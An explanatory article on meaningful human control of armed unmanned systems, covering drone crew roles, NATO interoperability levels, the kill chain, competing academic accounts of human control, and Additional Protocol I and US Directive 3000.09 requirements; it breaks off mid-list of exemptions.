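# Meaningful human control of unmanned systems: operator roles from intelligence gathering to loss of the data link

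## What is an unmanned system, and who controls it?

An unmanned system is a vehicle or munition with nobody on board, together with the control station, data link and crew that operate it. Armed forces use such systems in the air, on land, on the sea and under it, for jobs from watching a road to sinking a ship. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, they have become the main means of attack. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides and that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them every month.

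A person still has to decide what these machines watch, what they attack and what they do when they lose contact. The standard for that person's involvement is usually called meaningful human control. It requires people to have enough information, time and power over a use of force to be responsible for it. Diplomats, lawyers and soldiers have argued for years about how much is enough, and the answer depends a good deal on how the machine works and who operates it.

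### The parts, and the path of a command

NATO divides an unmanned aircraft system into five elements in STANAG 4586, its agreement on standard connections between control stations and unmanned aircraft. They are the air vehicle, the payload, the data link, the control system, and the launch and recovery equipment. The payload is whatever the aircraft carries to do its job, and NATO's definition includes sensors, weapons and pamphlets. The data link has one terminal in the aircraft and another with the controllers, who may be on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft. Unmanned boats and ground vehicles have much the same parts, though some use a cable instead of a radio link. A loitering munition is an expendable flying weapon that waits over an area before it attacks. Its vehicle and weapon are one object, and usually nobody plans to recover it.

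In a hypothetical example, an armed aircraft is ten hours into a patrol, with its crew on another continent. The crew member who runs the camera moves a hand controller to get a closer look at a truck. Software in the control station turns the movement into a standard message. Another program, which NATO calls the vehicle specific module, translates the message into the format used by that particular aircraft. The control terminal sends it by satellite to the terminal on board, and the camera turns.

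The aircraft sends video back to the control station, along with data such as the time and the camera's position. The station can pass the video on to headquarters or to intelligence analysts. NATO allows commands and video to use separate links, so a crew can lose the video and still be able to steer, or keep receiving clear video from an aircraft that no longer responds to commands.

A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal going up and back down travels at least 72,000 kilometres, which takes about a quarter of a second. The crew therefore sees the truck where it was a quarter of a second ago, and any command takes another quarter of a second to arrive. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers about eight metres in that half second. Video compression, encryption and ground networks add further delay. Half a second hardly matters when watching a road, but it matters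 a lot during a landing, which is one reason air forces have often given takeoff and landing to a separate crew near the runway with a direct radio link.

### The crew of a large drone, and a soldier with a small one

The best documented large armed drone is the American MQ-9 Reaper. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet lists a basic crew of two: a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who runs the sensors and guides the weapons. The sensor operator marks the target with a laser on the aircraft (Bentley, 2022, *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*). An archived Air Force Reserve job advertisement, *Sensor Operator*, also lists telling valid targets from invalid ones among the tasks, which requires judgment as well as skill with a camera.

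The two people at the controls of a Reaper need not be near the aircraft. Airman Magazine's *Airframe* places Reaper squadrons in Nevada, Missouri, South Dakota and South Carolina. The 919th Special Operations Wing's *MQ-9 Reaper* page lists a mission coordinator as an additional crew member "when required". The coordinator, typically an intelligence specialist, connects the two at the controls with analysts elsewhere who are watching the same video.

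The pilot is in charge of the aircraft and its crew, but permission to attack normally comes from a commander outside the control station, who acts under the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when force is allowed. A legal adviser on that commander's staff gives an opinion on whether a proposed attack complies with the law of war, but the adviser controls nothing on the aircraft and the commander makes the decision. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, distinguishes between people who authorise the use of a weapon, those who direct its use and those who operate it. It defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system."

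A soldier flying a small drone has far less support than a Reaper crew, but seldom works alone. In Ukraine, the typical small drone is the first-person-view drone, which the pilot steers through a live camera, often straight into the target. CSIS counts three to six people for one such strike: a pilot for each drone, somebody watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to strike. They may not be able to reach a lawyer, so the legal judgment has to come from training and from orders given beforehand. When the drone is itself the weapon, the pilot aims it by steering, so one person does the work that a Reaper crew divides between pilot and sensor operator.

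Small drones and the Reaper also differ in their data links. The delay from distance is negligible over a few kilometres of direct radio, but hills and jamming can cut the signal at any moment. Most small drones then fall or drift off course, according to CSIS, whereas a Reaper can fly itself to a preprogrammed area and wait for its crew to regain control.

### NATO's five levels

Different units or countries can also split control of one aircraft. NATO's STANAG 4586 describes the possibilities as five levels of interoperability. The right-hand column applies them to the invented patrol.

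| Level | What the unit can do | On the patrol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly | A headquarters watches video that the control station forwards |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft | Troops near the road pick up the video on their own terminal |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload | Those troops point the camera while the home crew flies |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery | A second control station takes over the flying |
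| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery | A crew at the airfield handles takeoff and landing |

In Edition 3 of the agreement, NATO defines the levels as independent of one another, explaining that controlling a sensor is separate from controlling the aircraft. A nation can even specify "control only" or "monitor only" within a level. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec nevertheless summarises level 5 as level 4 plus launch and recovery, as if each level included the ones below it. Levels 3 to 5 assume that somebody other than the unit that owns the aircraft is operating it or its payload.

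The levels describe what a control station can technically do but leave who has permission to do it to other documents, which is a large gap from the point of view of human control. Since a weapon is a payload, level 3 covers both a camera and a missile, and nobody can tell from the level alone whether the troops by the road may look at the truck or destroy it. NATO also leaves operators' proficiency and the concept of operations outside the agreement.

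### The steps of an attack

US and allied forces commonly divide an attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain. On the patrol, the steps would run as follows.

1. **Find.** The crew, or software on the video feed, detects a possible target: a truck where intelligence staff expected a weapons delivery.
2. **Fix.** The crew establishes exactly where the truck is and, as far as it can, what it is.
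3. **Track.** The camera stays on the truck, so that its position is known continuously.
4. **Target.** The commander decides whether to attack, with which weapon and at what moment, after checking for civilians and taking legal advice.
5. **Engage.** The pilot releases a missile, and the sensor operator holds the laser on the truck until impact.
6. **Assess.** The crew examines the result. If the truck is still moving, much of the sequence starts again.

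The STANAG 4586 glossary defines "targeting" as reporting a target's position accurately enough to support fire control. That is a measurement, whereas the target step in the list above is a decision. An engineer who offers "automated targeting" and an officer who hears the phrase may therefore understand it differently.

### Remote, semi-autonomous, autonomous

There is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so much of the debate borrows American definitions. The Department of Defense defines a remotely operated platform as one under the active control of an operator who is not physically on it. This definition concerns the vehicle, whereas the other main terms classify weapons by who selects the target.

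A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended, once activated, to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The department counts operator-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon because they also select and engage targets by themselves, though they are designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

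A "semi-autonomous" system can still be highly automated. The machine may find, identify and track potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target. Software can do most of the work in five of the six steps, provided an operator still chooses the target. "Fire and forget" homing missiles also qualify if crews use them in a way that makes it likely that the seeker will encounter only the target they chose.

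The selection has to be fairly specific. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but an order to hit any tank of a certain model in a valley falls outside the semi-autonomous category, because a model is not a specific target group. The distinction is less clear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the original selection still allows the drones to hunt them one by one.

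The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon *can* do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous one depends on what people *intend* it to do. Anduril's Altius drones show how much the two can differ. Just Security describes them as able to carry out a whole mission alone, and the company has marketed them with an operator in a supervisory role. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each engagement. To classify a drone, one therefore has to know the mode in which a unit runs it as well as the model.

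These definitions date from January 2023 and may change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. CSIS wants the new wording to cover software that assigns targets to many vehicles at once, because that software, rather than the vehicles, may select the targets.

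### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses different labels. The loop is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine does not act until the human approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless the human stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one.

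Even officials use the labels loosely. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive never uses the phrase "in the loop". Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets out how the department can approve weapons that select targets without further operator input. NATO's glossary uses "man-in-the-loop" for steering an aircraft by waypoints (points on a map that it passes in turn), not for approving an attack.

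The bigger problem is that a single label covers the whole machine, while control varies by function. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) separate four functions of a weapon: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, but a person chooses its target. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun targets automatically, using a motion detector, but has no autonomy in the other three functions.

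All three labels can apply to the patrol aircraft within a minute. Its autopilot holds a circle over the road and its camera follows the truck automatically, but the pilot can override the autopilot and the sensor operator can correct the camera, so both people are on the loop. The missile stays on its rail until the pilot releases it, so the pilot is in the loop for that decision. If the satellite link drops, the aircraft turns for its preprogrammed area and no one can override it, which puts the crew out of the loop.

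A label such as "in the loop" also doesn't show what the person knew or how long they had. An operator can be in the loop and only reflexively press a button to approve the strikes that a machine recommends. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons as saying that such an operator exercises little judgment, if any.

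## What makes human control meaningful?

Having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee control, so campaigners, military analysts and philosophers have tried to work out what else is needed. Most of them trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns against harm from weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, point to an earlier use in 2001–02, but they credit Article 36 with putting the phrase at the centre of the debate.

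### From a British pledge to a general standard

Article 36 was reacting to a contradiction in British policy. In March 2013 a junior defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 doctrine note from his own ministry had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. Letting the aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", according to the note, and "entirely legal" if the system properly assessed the requirements of the law and the rules of engagement. Article 36 thought the minister's promise meant little until the government explained what sort of control it had in mind. The group proposed three requirements, and allowed that there might be more:

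- Information: the operator and the others who plan the attack need adequate knowledge of the target area, of the reason for proposing any specific object as a target, of the mission's objectives, and of the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that setting.
- Action: "initiating the attack should require a positive action by a human operator."
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

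These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack can include several objects, but a weapon is no longer under meaningful control if it carries out successive attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and its surroundings. Somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, and Article 36 considered that clearly not enough on its own.

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2013 memo for diplomats, is more accommodating. It discusses sensor-fused munitions such as the SMArt 155, an artillery shell whose sensors search a chosen area and strike the first object that matches a programmed pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. A tractor or a school bus could also match. The commander controls this weapon through the pattern, the area and the length of the search. If the area is small and fixed and the search is short,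 the commander should know what else the weapon might hit. So even Article 36, which invented the standard, accepted limits set before launch as a form of control to some extent, although it also expected the commander to cancel the attack if necessary.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, examined how people control the weapons they already have. They looked at soldiers clearing a building, pilots firing at aircraft they can't see, ships launching cruise missiles, and the supervised systems that at least 30 countries use to shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. They concluded that control has three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, designers have built and tested the weapon, and armed forces have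 trained its operators, so that control is effective.

Horowitz and Scharre's main addition to Article 36's list is testing and training. They wanted the standard to cover otherwise legal weapons that become dangerous when they malfunction. They cite the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War in 2003 and killed the pilots. When a malfunctioning machine picks the target, perhaps nobody is responsible for the choice, a problem known as the accountability gap.

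They also show how much information is "adequate". A person needs enough to judge whether their own action is lawful, and can rely on others for the rest, though not blindly. The pilot on the invented patrol needn't personally establish that the truck is carrying weapons. The analysts who identified it remain responsible for that judgment, and the pilot is responsible for releasing the weapon.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, added time as a factor. Their four elements are predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. "Timely" means that the person acts while the information is still relevant, which could be a matter of days or a tiny fraction of a second. They also allow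 another system or process to intervene. Article 36 (2016), where Moyes was then managing partner, published almost the same list but asked for "timely human judgement and action", which rules out a mere reflex.

Roff and Moyes argue that humans must have control before, during and after the use of force, but that the legal judgment belongs at the tactical level, where somebody decides on a particular attack. A general order from a distant headquarters can't replace that judgment, and a weapon may not go on to another attack unless a person orders it to.

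### Tracking and tracing

These lists cover what an armed force should provide, but not why those things amount to control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) take an explanation from the philosophy of free will. They start from a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A powerful drug may stop a person from responding to reasons, while a brainwashed person may respond to reasons that are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to the people, the software and the weapon together as a single unit.

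Their tracking condition requires this whole system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To spell out "respond", they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement that children are near the target. A method of finding out tracks P if both of the following hold:

- If P were true, the method would indicate that children are there.
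- If P were false, it would not.

The system must then act accordingly, for example by holding fire when the people behind it would see the children as a reason not to shoot. Getting the right answer by luck doesn't count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but only by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

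The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects, as well as the fact that others may legitimately hold that person to account for it. The same person must meet both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. No one then meets the condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

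The responsible person can be far away, or may have made the crucial decision much earlier. A drunk driver may be incapable of good judgment at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. An attack can also be under human control and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because he or she has control of it.

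### The reflexive operator and the homing missile

Suppose that software on the patrol aircraft turns on a lamp in the control station whenever it classifies a vehicle as hostile, and that the operator fires a missile every time the lamp comes on. If a family is beside the vehicle and the software doesn't check for bystanders, the lamp still comes on, the operator fires, and the family dies. The system fails the tracking condition, and the operator has made no difference to the result.

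If the software detected bystanders reliably, the system might pass, but the credit would belong to its designers, since the operator would still press the button whenever the lamp came on. Tracing works similarly. The operator can't satisfy the condition because they don't know what makes the lamp come on, but the commander who set up the arrangement might, if the commander understood how often the lamp was wrong and accepted responsibility for the results. On this account the system may still be under human control, but any control lies with people other than the operator, so adding an operator who presses the button by reflex doesn't improve a badly controlled weapon.

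The homing missile is a harder case. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to reach the truck and nobody can recall it. Its seeker follows the truck's heat and would follow it past a school, because nothing in the missile responds to the presence of children. But the crew is part of the system, and would have held fire if there had been people near the road. The system therefore tracks the crew's reasons until launch, and after that only while the scene stays roughly as the crew judged it. In 30 seconds, a truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers half a kilometre and a person on foot about 40 metres. The crew can be fairly sure that stretch will stay clear on a desert road with nobody in sight, but not in a town.

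The missile passes the tracing test more easily, provided that the pilot knows the seeker's weaknesses and knows that others will attribute the launch to the pilot. Horowitz and Scharre reach much the same conclusion without using philosophical arguments. In their view, trained operators control even weapons they can't recall, because they understand how those weapons behave in particular environments. The missile is therefore acceptable, but only in some places and for short flights, and the crew has to do all its checking before the launch.

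### Three human roles, and no single level of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini, two Italian scholars who belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, define human control by deriving a role for a person from each of the main objections to autonomous weapons.

The *fail-safe actor* keeps a machine's mistake from turning into an unlawful attack. Software that has learned from data can make bizarre errors that a human would easily notice, so somebody must be in a position to notice them. The *accountability attractor* plays a large enough part in the decision for a court to hold them criminally responsible. War crimes generally require intent, knowledge or recklessness, so if no human had any of these, there might be nobody to convict for an act that would otherwise be a crime. The *moral agency enactor* ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect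 people's lives, bodies and property.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that attempts at a single rule to secure all three roles for every weapon end up either too loose or too strict. The Dutch government's "wider loop" approach places control in the planning of an attack. This helps little with targets that turn up later and leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch, possibly among civilians. A rule that requires a person to choose every target would be too strict, because it would hamper defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. Amoroso and Tamburrini instead propose different levels of control for different uses, adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. These levels describe who decides on the use of force, unlike NATO's five levels, which describe what a control station can do.

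| Level | Who does what | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Anywhere (default) |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Anywhere (default) |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets known in advance; unplanned targets in simple settings where a person confirms that there are no civilians |
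| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | Defence of sites or vehicles with people in them |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks on the basis of goals set beforehand | Nowhere |

The level of human control needed depends on the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming all make a weapon less predictable, so they count in favour of levels 1 and 2.

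The same reasoning applies within a single flight. On the patrol, the planned attack on the truck might go ahead at level 3. If an unplanned second vehicle appears near houses, a person should select or reject it as a target at level 1 or 2. Pointing the camera involves no force, so the scale doesn't cover it. No single level is right for the aircraft, so an armed force has to define the operator's role separately for each task.

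One weakness of the scheme is that states would have to agree on every exception to the default. Until they did, a ship's existing missile defence would break the rule whenever it ran at level 4. The line between levels 2 and 3 may also be less clear in practice, because people tend to over-trust automated advice. An operator who always takes the first suggestion on a list exercises no more judgment than one who always approves the system's choice.

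### Is the phrase too vague?

In 2014 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) noticed that diplomats had begun to use the phrase "meaningful human control" without saying what people were supposed to control. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* lists three possible objects of control: weapon systems, their critical functions and individual attacks. The choice affects the rules, since a force may control a weapon well in general but know very little about a particular attack. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the term could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Years later Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that there was still no consensus on the threshold.

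Roff and Moyes reply that "meaningful" was only a marker for work that governments still had to do. That is fair as history, but it doesn't help an operator who has to decide now. A better reply is that the law of war already depends on terms without exact thresholds. Commanders must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and armed forces apply this rule case by case even though, as Article 36 points out, nobody can say exactly where the tipping point lies. Whether a crew had meaningful control may have no clear answer, but narrower questions do, such as whether anyone had looked at the far side of the truck in the last minute.

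### Do people control crewed weapons any better?

In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control called for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly aborting any attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have lacked full awareness of target areas since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock can't be called back. They also point to soldiers who enter a room and may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a fighter, and to pilots who fire at aircraft beyond visual range knowing only what sensors and computers show them. Because nearly every weapon in history would fail this standard, it can't identify what is new about autonomous weapons.

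This argument is strong against requiring perfect control but much weaker against requiring any control at all. Supporters of the standard can apply it to crewed weapons as well, and Article 36 asked states to begin by explaining how they control the weapons they already own. Horowitz and Scharre also concede that a soldier who misjudges a situation may fire at the wrong person, whereas a fault in an autonomous weapon could lead it to attack many wrong targets. The risks can therefore differ even when people have the same control over each shot.

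### Does it ask for more than the law does?

The law of armed conflict requires that weapons and their use comply with its rules, but it doesn't explicitly require human control. Trabucco infers that little suggests a separate duty of control for a weapon that passes legal review. She also finds fault with each of Article 36's elements. She argues that commanders already have a legal duty to gather information, that requiring a positive action for each attack loses the speed that is the point of autonomy, and that accountability applies after the attack, so it doesn't change how the machine behaves.

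The NGO Article 36 never claimed that existing rules explicitly required meaningful human control, which is why it wanted a treaty. Roff and Moyes nevertheless find a basis for the requirement in Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They read this to mean that humans must exercise judgment over each attack. They also worry that autonomy will lead "attack" to mean a whole day of strikes across a province, so that one decision in the morning would technically comply. On accountability, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who know beforehand that they are responsible have a reason to prevent the harm.

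The legal question is still open, but an armed force can adopt a stricter standard than the law requires. It has practical reasons to do so, because a crew that doesn't understand its weapon will also miss targets and hit its own side.

Trabucco proposes looking for control across the whole life of a weapon, from design through planning to the attack. In her fictional example, a Reaper with AI predicts that an enemy vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks for permission to strike. The operator is still thinking when the aircraft fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. If we ask only whether the operator had control, we overlook the planner who had authorised the aircraft to strike in remote areas and the designers who gave it that ability. Her proposal seems right, but spreading control over many people makes it easier for each of them to assume that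 somebody else had it.

### Wood's case for control without supervision

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, goes furthest in separating control from supervision. Wood (2026) argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon that selects and attacks targets unsupervised, if they set tight enough limits beforehand. He calls requiring direct control over every attack a "ban in disguise". Such a requirement would also outlaw missile defences that armed forces have used for decades.

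Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent commander who knows this keeps it away from farms and building sites, or uses it at night, when the farmers are at home. The commander can also restrict the area and duration of its use, require several sensors to agree before an attack, and program it not to strike anything with certain markings, and each of these limits rules out some outcomes. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and he holds that humans need to be in the policy loop.

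Wood also rejects tracking as a condition. A thermostat can't detect that a sick colleague is coming to visit and needs a warmer room, but its owner still controls it. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle, though in a criminally negligent way. These examples weaken the case for tracking less than Wood supposes, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracking to the people and the machine together, and they accept that a commander can control a weapon that can't recognize important moral facts.

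The main disagreement is about what happens when the facts change after the last human decision. Wood accepts that civilians may then die and compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. But a grenade explodes within seconds, whereas a loitering munition may search for hours while the commander's knowledge of the area gets older. Wood says that precautions must increase with the distance in space and time, but he does not say when they stop being enough, which is the most important question for a long patrol.

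His distinction between "will-extending" and "will-offloading" systems is more useful in practice. A weapon extends its user's will if the user has decided what to attack and understands the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do. Software that recommends targets can be will-offloading, because a person who simply defers to it has handed over the decision, even if they still press every button. An unsupervised weapon may therefore be under better control than a supervised one whose crew accepts recommendations without thinking.

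Wood's conclusion assumes that armed forces act in good faith and excludes weapons that go on learning in the field. He says that his argument is not a case for using autonomous weapons. He also notes that UN negotiators now prefer "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) would replace control with "meaningful human command".

### Five working conditions

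Whatever the name, these accounts overlap enough to yield five conditions that one can check for a particular task.

1. Information: the person who decides knows enough about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects to judge whether the action is lawful, and that knowledge is still current.
2. Time: the person has long enough to consider the information and to say no. Fifteen seconds may be plenty for a crew that has watched a truck for an hour, and far too little for one that has just been handed an alert.
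3. Understanding: the person knows how the system behaves, in what conditions it fails, and what it will do if nobody answers.
4. Power to intervene: the person can refuse the action and, for as long as the weapon permits, stop or divert it. If that power ends at release, limits on place, duration and target have to cover everything that follows.
5. An identifiable person responsible: before the action, everyone involved can name who is making the decision, and the person named knows it too.

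The reflexive operator has the power to refuse but lacks information and understanding, and more time wouldn't help. The crew with the homing missile can meet all five conditions at launch but loses the power to intervene a moment later. None of the authors gives a number for how fully each condition must be met. That depends on what can go wrong. An operator who points the camera at the wrong truck can turn the camera away, but one who has sent a missile there may have only seconds to divert it, or no chance at all.

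## What do law and policy require?

The law of war already requires people to find out what they are attacking and to stop if they turn out to be wrong. Governments agree that this law covers autonomous weapons, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), but they disagree about whether it is enough. The United States has added its own policy, and a Senate committee wants to write parts of it into statute. Many other states want a treaty, but in November 2026 a UN conference failed to agree to negotiate one.

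### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions is the main written source of law on the conduct of attacks. Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are parties. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts the rules of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding on its forces.

Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The truck on the invented patrol is a civilian vehicle that qualifies because it is carrying weapons. Once the driver has unloaded them and is taking the family home, it probably no longer qualifies. The truck's legal status can change while the camera is on it.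 If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one.

Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is what a commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so an attack may be lawful even if it kills bystanders nobody could have foreseen, or unlawful even if, by luck, it kills no civilians. The commander also has to know about both the likely harm and the military advantage. The crew can see three people at a roadside stall, but perhaps only headquarters knows whether the weapons in a targeted truck are meant for an attack that night or bound for a warehouse.

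Article 57 lists precautions, the practical steps that make the other two duties possible. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also warn civilians if circumstances permit. What is feasible depends on the situation. A Reaper crew that has watched a road for an hour can check far more than a soldier whose small drone has ten minutes of battery left.

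| Duty | Who has it under Article 57 | On the patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that the target is a military objective | Those who plan or decide on the attack | The commander, relying on analysts and the crew's video |
| Choose a weapon, method and time that spare civilians | Those who plan or decide on the attack | The commander, and the planners who chose the aircraft's weapons |
| Refrain from a disproportionate attack | Those who plan or decide on the attack | The commander, after legal advice |
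| Cancel or suspend the attack if the facts change | Nobody is named | Anyone who can still stop it |

The commander's duties don't excuse the crew. A pilot who fires at people who are obviously surrendering commits a crime even if a superior ordered it.

### Who has to stop an attack?

Under Article 57, an attack must stop "if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one". The same applies if the target turns out to have special protection, as a hospital does, or if the expected civilian harm would now be excessive. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that this duty binds only people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack.

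That reading covers several people on the patrol. Until the missile is released, the commander can withdraw permission and the pilot can hold fire. While it is in flight, the sensor operator can move the laser spot off the road. An intelligence analyst who notices a school bus first can't stop the missile but can call the crew, so an armed force that takes the duty seriously gives analysts a quick way to reach them.

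On the British reading, the duty ends when the power to stop the attack ends, so an armed force might escape the duty by buying missiles without an abort function. The rest of Article 57 partly prevents this. If the crew has two missiles that could each destroy the truck, but can divert only one of them after launch, the commander should choose that one when the truck is near a town.

No rule prohibits a weapon merely because nobody can call it back, but the wording of the duty in Article 57 presupposes someone who could notice that the facts have changed. If a loitering munition searches for two hours and nobody is watching, nothing "becomes apparent" to anyone. A lawyer could conclude that the duty never arises, or that launching such a weapon where facts change quickly was already a failure to take precautions. The second reading fits the article's purpose much better.

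### What the American directive covers

American forces must also follow Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The department excludes mines, unarmed platforms and manually guided munitions, among which it counts laser-guided weapons. The directive therefore doesn't apply to the patrol's laser-guided missile, but it would apply to a heat-seeking missile, which counts as semi-autonomous. It presumably also excludes a first-person-view drone that a pilot steers all the way into its target, unless software takes over for the final approach.

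For the weapons it does cover, the central rule is that the design must allow commanders and operators to use "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association points out that this standard has lacked a clear definition. The rule also applies to design, not use, so a weapon that allows good judgment can still have an operator who doesn't use any. A separate paragraph requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

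The department is more specific about the interface between operator and weapon. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand and give transparent feedback on the system's status, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It should also make clear which actions operators have to perform and which the system will perform. These requirements are meant to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets. A lamp that simply lights up when software classifies a vehicle as hostile seems unlikely to do that. The department also wants the relevant personnel to be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources.

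The most concrete provision covers a weapon that exceeds its limits. Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Suppose that on the patrol an operator authorises a weapon to attack the truck on a particular three-kilometre stretch of road within ten minutes. If the truck turns off towards a village, or the ten minutes run out, the weapon must end the attack or get further operator input before continuing.

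For this to work, somebody has to turn intentions into limits that software can compare with a clock and a map. The directive contains no figures for those limits. It also doesn't explain what should happen if the weapon asks and nobody can hear it, although the wording leaves only one option in that case, which is to end the engagement. (The 2012 version had a separate rule for lost communications.)

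The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not promise the lowest possible risk, and it notes that minimising failures does not mean never attacking anything.

### Senior review, exemptions and waiver

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design. Among other things, they check that it allows for human judgment, includes the terminate-or-ask behaviour and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman look for evidence from testing. By then the department's lawyers must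 have finished their review, and developers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended.

A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures requires a new review. For example, a weapon that officials approved for finding ships at sea needs another review before it can use new software to look for trucks. A weapon with both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode also needs approval.

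Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only materiel (objects, not people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles, also only against materiel;
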